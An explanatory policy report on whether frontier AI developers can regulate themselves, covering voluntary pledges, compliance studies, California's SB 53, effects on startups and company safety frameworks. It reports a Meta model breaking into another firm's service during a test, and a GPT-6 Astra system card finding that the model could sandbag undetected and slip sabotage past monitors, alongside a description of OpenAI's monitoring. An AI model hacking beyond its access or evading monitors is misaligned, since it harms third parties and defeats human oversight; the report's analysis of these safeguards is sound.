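# Can frontier AI developers regulate themselves? Voluntary safety commitments, binding rules and the effect on startups

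## Frontier developers, startups and the forms of self-regulation

In industry self-regulation, companies set rules for their own conduct, alone or jointly, without a legal duty to do so. The companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models have governed most of their safety work this way. They publish policies on which abilities they regard as dangerous, sign pledges with governments, and largely judge their own compliance. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a White House accord along the same lines. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the accord as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves.

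### Who trains frontier models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available when it is trained, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Because the frontier moves every few months, lawmakers who want to regulate it need a fixed threshold. California set one in 2025 in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion), including any later fine-tuning by its developer. A company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer under the law. It is a "large" frontier developer, with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

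Few companies can afford to lead in either computing power or capability. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, covers the five with the most computing power: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, also known as xAI. The leaders in capability are much the same. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a November ranking based on nine tests, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon close behind. Meta caught up in October with Muse Wonder, its first frontier model according to Patience's *Edition 15* (2026). Staying in this group is expensive. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Leading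 AI companies*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

The Chinese developers trail the leaders. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* identifies DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. Several of these release open-weight models, meaning that they publish the trained parameters so that others can run and modify the model. How far such models trail depends on the measure. When Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a harder set of tests in October, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader went from 3 points to 12, and the best one that people could actually download was 26 points behind. Epoch AI puts the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months. For hacking, a rule aimed only at the leaders would therefore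 work for perhaps half a year before a comparable model was free to download.

The usual case for outside rules rests on externalities, which are harms to people who had no part in the activity that caused them. Factory smoke is the textbook example. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes an AI example that Meta disclosed in August 2026. During a cybersecurity test of Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1, an outside firm's configuration error left the model with access to the internet. The model found a weakness in another company's service, broke in and made unauthorised changes. That company had to deal with the intrusion, though it had nothing to gain from the test.

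Meta had its own reasons to avoid this, including embarrassment. But a developer deciding whether to spend another month on testing will weigh all of its own potential losses, and other people's only as far as courts, customers or the press force it to. It will therefore tend to spend less on safety than everyone affected would collectively want. Lawsuits after the fact close part of that gap, but probably not for the largest harms. SB 53 addresses single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. For a company just over the act's revenue threshold, $1 billion is about two years of gross revenue.

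### Three kinds of AI startup

Rules for frontier developers affect AI startups in quite different ways depending on where a startup gets its model, though founders and investors often talk about these startups as one group.

Many startups build products on another company's model and pay for each use. Because they don't train models, a rule about training places no duty on them, but it affects them when their supplier raises prices, delays a release or withdraws a model. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, shows how exposed such a firm can be to its suppliers. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Harvey's gross margin fell from about 50% to minus 50% by June 2026 because of what it paid for models. It was then spending $1.50 in direct costs for each dollar of sales. No safety rule caused this, but government action can have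 a similar effect. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that barred non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. The directive was aimed at Anthropic, but it would have affected any startup with foreign staff or customers that had built on either model.

Harvey, one of the startups that modify open-weight models, saw its margin turn positive again after it built its own model on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes a fuller version of the method, in which a company continues training a strong open-weight model on its own data, then trains it for particular tasks in several further rounds. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, is exploring this, as are larger firms such as Thomson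 Reuters and C3 AI. C3 AI had already tried easier options. Letting a model look up the company's documentation gave an 11% pass rate on its internal coding test, and adding agents and tools brought frontier models to around 60%, at about two minutes per answer.

These firms depend on others continuing to publish weights. In July 2026 nearly 200 US startups told President Trump that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would kill hundreds of them and give the market to Anthropic, according to Constantin (2026), in *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*. Washington debated a ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Startups that modify a model may also wonder whether doing so makes them legally responsible for it. Under SB 53 it seems not to in ordinary cases, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use,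 the 10^26 operations. If a law did make them responsible, they would be vouching for models they could not fully inspect, since Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the full recipe for its training data.

The remaining startups hope to train frontier models themselves, so the rules apply to them directly. SB 53 places fewer duties on these companies while their revenue is small. They must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but they need to write and follow a full safety framework only once their revenue exceeds $500 million. Because computing is so expensive, a frontier developer below that threshold is an unusual small business, with little revenue but very large sums from investors.

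### From one company's policy to a statute

Several arrangements lie between a company answering only to itself and one answering to a regulator. They differ in who writes the rules, who checks that the company follows them, and who punishes violations.

| Form | Who writes the rule | Who checks | Who punishes a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's policy | The company | The company, or an auditor it chooses | Nobody with legal power; staff, customers and the press can make it costly |
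| Joint pledge | Several companies, often with a government | Mostly each company, reporting on itself | Nobody directly; a government can threaten to legislate |
| Co-regulation | Industry, with a public authority's approval | An industry body or independent assessor, under public oversight | The industry body first, the public authority behind it |
| Statute with a regulator | The legislature, often leaving detail to the regulator | The regulator, using reports and inspections | The regulator or a court, with fines or orders |

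Co-regulation, in which industry drafts or runs the rules and a public authority approves or enforces them, is probably the least familiar of these. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) points to financial reporting, advertising, privacy and product safety as fields that have benefited from structures between purely voluntary conduct and formal enforcement. BBB National Programs runs industry self-regulation schemes, so it has reason to favor such structures, but its distinction between review and accountability is still useful. Under a June 2026 executive order, developers may let federal officials examine a model before release. Officials learn something from that, but a company that declines, or that releases the model anyway, has broken no rule. Accountability would also need a published standard and someone independent to measure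 the company against it.

Voluntary and binding rules are similar in content. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six US state bills, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, a pledge that companies signed in Seoul in 2024 and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine contained the same four demands: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's risks, and reduce them. A company can therefore do roughly the same things under a pledge as under a law, but only the law obliges it to continue when it would rather stop.

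Real arrangements can also fit more than one row of the table. SB 53 is a statute with civil penalties, but each large developer decides much of what it must comply with, because it writes its own framework, including the thresholds at which it will treat a model as dangerous. The act requires the developer to follow that framework and to publish a justification for any material change. It leaves outside evaluation optional.

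Voluntary promises can gain some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public. BBB National Programs cites FTC cases against DoNotPay and Air AI over unsubstantiated AI claims. A developer that announced a safeguard it did not have might face similar action, but for the false statement rather than the dangerous conduct. Negligence law addresses the conduct more directly. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford relays an argument by the legal scholars Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung that existing tort law, the law of compensation for harm, already covers careless AI development. Courts judge reasonable care partly by what other firms in the field do, so a practice that began as a pledge can become the standard for judging a company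 that skipped it. The weakness of this approach is that someone has to suffer harm before anyone can sue.

### Two separate questions

Arguments about regulating frontier AI developers tend to treat two questions as one, although answering either does not settle the other. The first is whether voluntary commitments can replace external rules, and the second is whether safety obligations on leading developers hold back smaller firms.

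If every developer had broken every pledge it ever signed, that would be a strong reason to want firmer rules, but it wouldn't show what those rules would cost a company of ten people. A law that costs startups nothing may still be useless. For example, a duty to publish a safety policy is cheap for everyone but prevents very little if nobody checks whether the company follows it. A rule can also be both necessary and expensive, and then someone has to weigh the benefit against the cost, which requires more than evidence that startups suffer or that the danger is real.

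Voluntary commitments may also harm small firms. In August 2026 the White House agreed a framework with the leading companies for the pre-release reviews, which can take up to 30 days for each model, but declined to publish it. According to accounts Nolan gathered, it covers only closed models. Some observers thought this would help developers of open-weight models, who would face fewer obstacles. Others feared that customers would move to closed products because they appeared to have government approval. Neither side had much evidence, since the framework was unpublished. Still, it raised the concern that incumbents would gain an advantage, even though it imposed no binding obligations.

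Neither Harvey's trouble nor the objection from the 200 startups measures the burden of a safety obligation on a frontier developer. Harvey's trouble came from its suppliers' prices, and the startups were objecting to a possible ban on Chinese models, not to a duty on OpenAI or Google to test their own models. Both episodes do show that startups are vulnerable to decisions that others make.

### Where the main parties stand

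The White House prefers voluntary standards and wants a light federal law that would override state laws. Basu reports that President Trump described the September accord as "morally binding" and that his adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. Free-market analysts share this preference but do not always trust the administration to act on it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Nolan that the unpublished review scheme amounted to a "de facto licensing regime".

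Some developers ask for regulation. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023 and published a blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the blueprint provision by provision. Anthropic has proposed transparency rules that would apply only to the largest developers, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only a start. A company has a respectable reason to want a binding rule, because it would hold rivals to the same standard. Sceptics suspect regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules for their own benefit.

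Critics of self-regulation want publicly enforceable duties. On 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined a coalition letter urging the president to release the review framework (ARI, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would give oversight to a civilian agency. California's latest proposals go further, with emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the laboratories, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Wildeford defends voluntary commitments as a sensible first stage, backed by negligence suits, and expects that binding rules will have to follow.

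Investors and founders fear rules written with large firms in mind. *The Little Tech Agenda*, by the venture capitalists Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups. California's legislators had some sympathy, and SB 53's stated aims include "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". But they added that smaller companies' models may one day also pose catastrophic risks, and that more legislation may then be needed.

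## Joint pledges to governments and how well they were kept

Frontier developers have made three main joint pledges to governments. Seven US companies made eight safety commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023, and nine more joined over the following year. In May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Six companies signed the latest pledge, the 2026 Accord, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed all three.

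The pledges offer limited evidence on whether voluntary commitments can replace external rules, because no government tracked whether companies kept them. Academic researchers scored compliance with the 2023 pledge in detail. For the Seoul pledge, the clearest test is whether companies published a promised document on time. The first deadlines under the 2026 Accord fall on 31 December 2026, so there is little evidence yet on whether companies will keep it.

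| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | New models stronger than any then released; for later signatories, stronger than the company's own best | Models that match or exceed the most capable ones | Frontier models, during training as well as after release |
| Precision | Eight topics, ranging from specific actions to general aims | A list of what a safety framework must contain; each company sets its own danger thresholds | Four layers of control, with no standard for how good each must be |
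| Deadline | None | February 2025, for publishing a framework | None at signing; the companies later accepted dates in December 2026 and January 2027 |
| Verification | None, apart from companies' own reports on new models | Anyone can read the framework, but nobody has the job of checking that the company follows it | An auditor that the company hires, who reports to its board |
| Penalty | None | None | None |
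| Exit | Companies "intend" to continue until regulation covers the same issues | No end date or withdrawal procedure | No end date or withdrawal procedure; a mention of possible future laws |

### The White House commitments of 2023

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* contains the original July text. Two of the eight commitments concerned safety before release. Companies would have staff and outside experts attack major new models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and would work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments. For security, they would protect unreleased model weights from theft and reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other four commitments, listed under public trust, were to mark AI-generated sound and images, report what new models can and cannot do, research harms such as bias, and build AI that helps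 with problems like cancer and climate change.

These promises differ in how much they require and how easily anyone could tell whether a company had kept them. It is easy to tell whether a company offers rewards for reporting flaws in its AI systems, but whether it gives priority to research on societal risks is much more a matter of opinion. A promise to build useful AI requires little of an AI company, which already has reason to do so.

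The July promises that mentioned particular models applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the examples of that frontier included GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. On the day the companies signed, these promises therefore covered no model that the public could use. They also left out models from companies that were still catching up. If Inflection, one of the seven signatories, had released a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 a month later, it could have skipped the red-teaming without breaking its pledge, however dangerous the model was.

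That clause would have required very little of the eight companies that joined in September 2023, including Adobe, IBM and Salesforce, since few of them were likely to overtake OpenAI. For these companies, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* changed the scope to models more powerful than the most advanced one the company itself had produced. Cohere, another September signatory, therefore committed to red-teaming its next flagship even if the model trailed GPT-4. The new clause left a different gap, because it did not cover models that merely equalled the company's best one, however many it released.

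The September text also added qualifications. Red-teaming and information sharing had to be consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations. Companies had to pay attention to the listed dangers, such as help with making weapons, only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Much of this is sensible for a firm that sells business software. But companies negotiate their own contracts, so they can partly decide what the exception for contractual obligations covers.

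In both versions, the companies intended the commitments to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force, but neither version named anyone to decide when that had happened. California's SB 53 now requires safety reporting from frontier developers, but it is only a state law and does not cover marking AI-generated images. A signatory could therefore argue about equally well that the pledge has lapsed or that it still applies.

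The drafters probably expected this problem to be short-lived. The July document called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the administration promised to pursue bipartisan legislation. Congress passed no such law. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody formally cancelled the companies' pledges.

### Scoring the 2023 commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to find out what the sixteen signatories did. It divides the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the White House's own wording, and scores every company on each one. A company received a 1 if its public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and a 0 otherwise.

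The researchers had to decide much of what the commitments required. For instance, the companies had promised to empower their trust and safety teams. To score a 1, a company had to identify such a team and show that it gave the team adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs, recording a source and a quotation for each, and agreed on 363, or about 76%. The whole group discussed the rest and attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments. Such wording also gives companies plenty of room to interpret the commitments in their own favour.

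The researchers relied only on what the companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis so that each company would control its own score by deciding what to publish.

The average score was about 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%, but it signed only in July 2024 and had five months to produce evidence, while the other companies had more than fifteen.

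The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers. They averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for those who signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments more closely, rather than that joining the association or signing early made companies behave better. This seems right, since the White House had started with the companies it most wanted to reach, and the commitments described the kind of work those companies did.

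The companies scored lowest on security for model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia and Apple. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats, although every signatory had promised one.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could have protected its weights carefully without saying so, and it might have had good reason, since a detailed account of its security could help attackers. Several of the eleven also did not develop many models of their own, and Meta was giving away the weights of its main models at the time. Still, each of the three indicators was met by at least one company, so some disclosure was possible.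 The 17% is good evidence that companies disclosed little but weak evidence about how well they protected their weights.

Companies averaged 34% on the commitment on outside reports of flaws, and eight scored zero. Silence is harder to excuse here because a reward for reporting flaws works only if people know it exists, so these zeros come much closer to showing broken promises.

Scores of one are ambiguous too, because a company may have done what it pledged for other reasons. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, for example, but they had reason to do that anyway because it is how they advertise. To show that the pledge changed anything, a study would need to compare signatories with similar companies that had not signed, or the same companies before and after signing. Wang and colleagues made neither comparison, and they recommend that future pledges require companies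 to explain what they did differently as a result.

Some companies earned points without doing anything. The commitment to mark AI-generated content had the highest average score, 92%, but half the signatories passed automatically because they made no audio or image models. This commitment accounted for four of the 30 indicators, or 13 percentage points, so a company that made only text models could automatically earn as many points from it as Apple earned in total. The researchers also gave credit for good steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta scored a 1 for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

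Public reporting counted for more of the overall percentage than red-teaming, with seven indicators to three, because the White House had written more separate phrases about reporting. A company that published thorough reports but tested poorly would therefore score higher than one that did the opposite.

On the individual indicators, only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed for all the listed risks. They were also the only two to show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Only Google and Inflection met the indicator on empowering their safety teams. No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI.

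Wang and colleagues recount that in 2024 Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. Heikkilä found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, and less on information sharing, outside reports of flaws and public reporting. These findings broadly match the later scores. Since the companies could have used their replies to describe unpublicised work, the match makes it slightly less likely that the low scores were entirely due to companies not publicising what they had done.

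Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. They want commitments to fit each company's place in the supply chain, so that a firm with no models of its own does not promise to guard model weights. They also want the public to be able to verify the results, for example through a report each company publishes six months after signing.

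### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The Seoul pledge came before that study but was already more precise. According to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*, the sixteen signatories included Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Neither White House pledge includes a Chinese company. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework setting out what level of risk from its models it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

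The companies also committed not to develop or deploy models "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated", according to the UK technology secretary, Michelle Donelan. This is the most demanding promise in any of the three pledges, since it could require a company to abandon a model it had already paid for. But each company sets its own risk threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it, so a company that never wants to stop can set the threshold high or conclude that its safeguards are good enough.

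The promise to publish is easier to judge, because anyone can check whether a document was out by a given date. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before they signed, so for them the pledge confirmed an existing practice. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, published theirs in the days before the Paris summit. The timing suggests that the deadline had an effect. For most of the 2023 commitments, there is no such evidence. xAI had only a draft ready by the deadline. It promised a final version within three months but took about six.

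Four more companies had joined the pledge by early 2025, bringing the total to twenty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks that year. The other eight had therefore missed a deadline they accepted voluntarily, even though each company could write its own framework. They faced no formal consequence. Later counts would be weaker evidence of whether companies kept the pledge, because California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a framework since January 2026, and a company that publishes one now may simply be obeying the law.

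The twelve companies out of twenty that wrote a framework included nearly all the leading US developers, which makes the result better than it may look. But writing a framework was the easiest part of the pledge. It takes a small team a few months, whereas following the framework could mean delaying a product worth billions of dollars.

### The text of the 2026 Accord

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began thinking about the 2026 Accord at a White House state dinner only the week before the signing, according to a source cited in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). He then drafted it, according to reports collected in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (by then part of SpaceX) signed it alongside the president. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign,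 although both had joined the two earlier pledges.

The document has one page of text and one page of signatures. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of it and describes its "four layers of controls and audits".

The first layer is internal controls. A company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biological security and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models do not hack or gain access to technical systems in unintended ways, a response to the break-ins that several developers had disclosed over the summer. The monitoring runs during training as well as deployment, which goes further than the 2023 commitments. Those tied red-teaming to public releases, so they barely covered harm that a model caused inside the laboratory.

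The second layer is an internal team that makes sure the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that any problems get fixed. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same things. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors. The staff who operate the controls report to it, as do auditors inside and outside the company, and it makes sure the company deals with what they find.

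Banks and other large companies have long used a similar structure for financial controls. It can work well for a problem that management would like to fix but does not know about, because nobody involved has a reason to object. For example, if an auditor finds that a supposedly isolated test system is connected to the internet, the auditor tells the board committee, the committee asks management to fix it, and the internal team confirms the fix.

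The harder case is a problem that would be expensive to fix. An auditor might conclude, a month before the planned release, that a company cannot reliably control its newest model. The auditor reports this to the board committee, which is supposed to ensure a remedy, but the directors also answer to shareholders, who want the release. If the directors decide that the remedy can wait, the accord gives the auditor no further recourse. It has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to hold back a model, and it does not require the audit to be published or sent to the government. The signatories say the four layers will give the public confidence in the technology, but the public may not see any of the reports.

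The wording leaves some doubt about how much the companies promised. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarizes the pledge as saying that companies training and deploying frontier models "should" establish the four layers, which describes good practice for the industry without committing anyone to it. In a firmer sentence near the end, the signatories declare that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. The companies therefore made a real promise to have the four layers but promised almost nothing about their quality. A company with three people on its internal team and a brief annual audit could claim to comply.

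Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the six companies already followed several of the recommended practices before they signed, and that leading laboratories had internal guardrails, which did not always hold. Anyone who scores the accord in two years will have the same difficulty as Wang and colleagues in separating what the companies did because they signed from what they were already doing.

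### How people received it

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no mechanism for enforcing the accord, which Trump had called "morally binding". Trump said he was leaving the companies to police themselves because frontier models are very complex and hard for outsiders to get into. This reason has some merit, since the people who best understand a new model mostly work for the company that trained it, and a regulator would have to hire them away or learn from them. But it is hard to reconcile with the accord's third layer, which depends on outsiders being able to judge whether a developer's controls work.

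*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the document as a path towards a self-regulatory standard and "in many ways a positive step", but says that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it a start, so even some signatories did not regard it as a complete system.

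Critics thought the accord was the wrong kind of measure. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the competitive race would reduce the harm, because developers make unsafe decisions and the public bears the consequences. The accord does little to address this externality. A board may learn more from an audit about the risks its company creates for other people, but the audit does not make the company pay for them.

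Two auditors accepted the basic design but objected that it has no rules for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called this a giant loophole, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) warned that careful auditors need protection from careless ones who undercut them. Both work in the business that such rules would favour, and Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments. Their point is still fair, because without such rules companies can choose an undemanding auditor.

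Supporters can reply that the accord need not be permanent. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the signatories accepted that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into laws and regulations. This is weaker than the 2023 text, where the White House said that managing AI's risks would require new laws. Congress was also applying little pressure at the time. Duball reports that Trump continued to oppose federal legislation. Duball also reports that the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said technological change had made an earlier House task force's legislative ideas obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". A pledge is more persuasive when the alternative is a law, and in September 2026 the companies had little reason to expect a federal one.

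### What the signatories have done since

The government moved first. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force adopted its charter in mid-October.

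On 3 December, nine weeks after the signing, the task force met the six companies and agreed the first dates. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The last commitment is weaker, as the White House said only that each company "will aim to have" its independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post).

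The dates are an improvement on the September text. Whether a company has hired an auditor is a factual question, as was whether it had published a safety framework after the Seoul summit, and outsiders will be able to read the roadmaps. The dates may also add a little legal risk, since a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor could face an FTC deception case.

The standards remain internal, however, so each company can decide what counts as the minimum. They are also due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the auditors will begin work before their clients have settled what the controls must achieve. As Stan points out, the commitments are still voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, meet every other deadline, and still have no completed audit a year later.

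## Company safety frameworks and the clauses that let them change

The six companies that signed the 2026 Accord already have published safety frameworks to build on as they draw up their internal standards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's survey of twelve such frameworks, includes one from each of them. Frameworks are the kind of document that companies promised at Seoul, and they contain most of the detail that the joint pledges lack. Companies can revise their own frameworks, and the leading ones have done so often.

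### From a named danger to a release decision

In a safety framework, a company identifies a danger, such as an AI model helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and then defines a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the company would start to worry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

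Staff test each new model and compare the results with the threshold. This takes judgment, because no test measures the danger directly. A model may answer virology questions better than most experts and still be of little use to an amateur who can't keep cell cultures alive. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, partly because its most accurate tests changed so often, and began asking staff to argue that a model was still far enough from the threshold.

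If a model has crossed the threshold, the company applies the matching safeguards. For the biological threshold above, Anthropic uses classifiers (AI systems that screen conversations and block dangerous ones), rewards people who find ways around them, and protects the model's weights from theft. The company then decides whether to release the model and publishes its reasoning. Most developers do this in a system card, a safety report released with the model. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months.

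At Anthropic, internal experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They make this decision before informing the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors. The board and the trust must also approve the decision if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway.

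OpenAI has had a Safety Advisory Group since its first framework in December 2023, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body must approve a safety case before a model's broad release, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. A safety case is a documented argument that the model is safe enough.

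Nobody outside these companies can block a release under the frameworks, but employees have some influence. Anthropic shows the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously.

### A worked example: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, with a High and a Critical threshold for each. OpenAI applied the framework to GPT-6 Astra, the forerunner of GPT-6.2 Astra, in August 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

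On 7 August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). The company added safeguards without waiting for firmer evidence. Its framework requires them for a Critical model even when only the company uses it, which makes sense because a model that can break into well-protected systems is dangerous before any customer has used it.

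OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the measures, some of which the company took in response to an earlier security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also isolated the computers on which models run code and extended its monitoring to all of Astra's tool use.

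The monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who should stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

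By 1 September, OpenAI had run more tests and concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning. It had trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably and started monitoring customers' use of tools. It also planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

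In some respects the framework worked as intended. OpenAI found a danger, accepted delays and large costs, and told the public before the release. It may not have acted entirely voluntarily, because SB 53 had required it since January to follow whatever framework it published. But OpenAI chose the threshold itself, and it applied the safeguards while the evidence was still preliminary.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also gives reasons for doubt. Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI pointed out that these results came mostly from tests where it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. That is a fair reply,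 but the release depended on monitoring as one of its main safeguards.

The standard for those safeguards was also new. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but did not itself specify them. OpenAI defined much of its stronger security in the weeks after the Hugging Face incident and the warning about Astra, shortly before it decided that Astra met the standard for a Critical model.

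### The three leading frameworks compared

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025; OpenAI has promised a revision | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Thresholds | Non-novel chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; sabotage by AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | High and Critical levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Critical capability levels, plus tracked capability levels in some domains |
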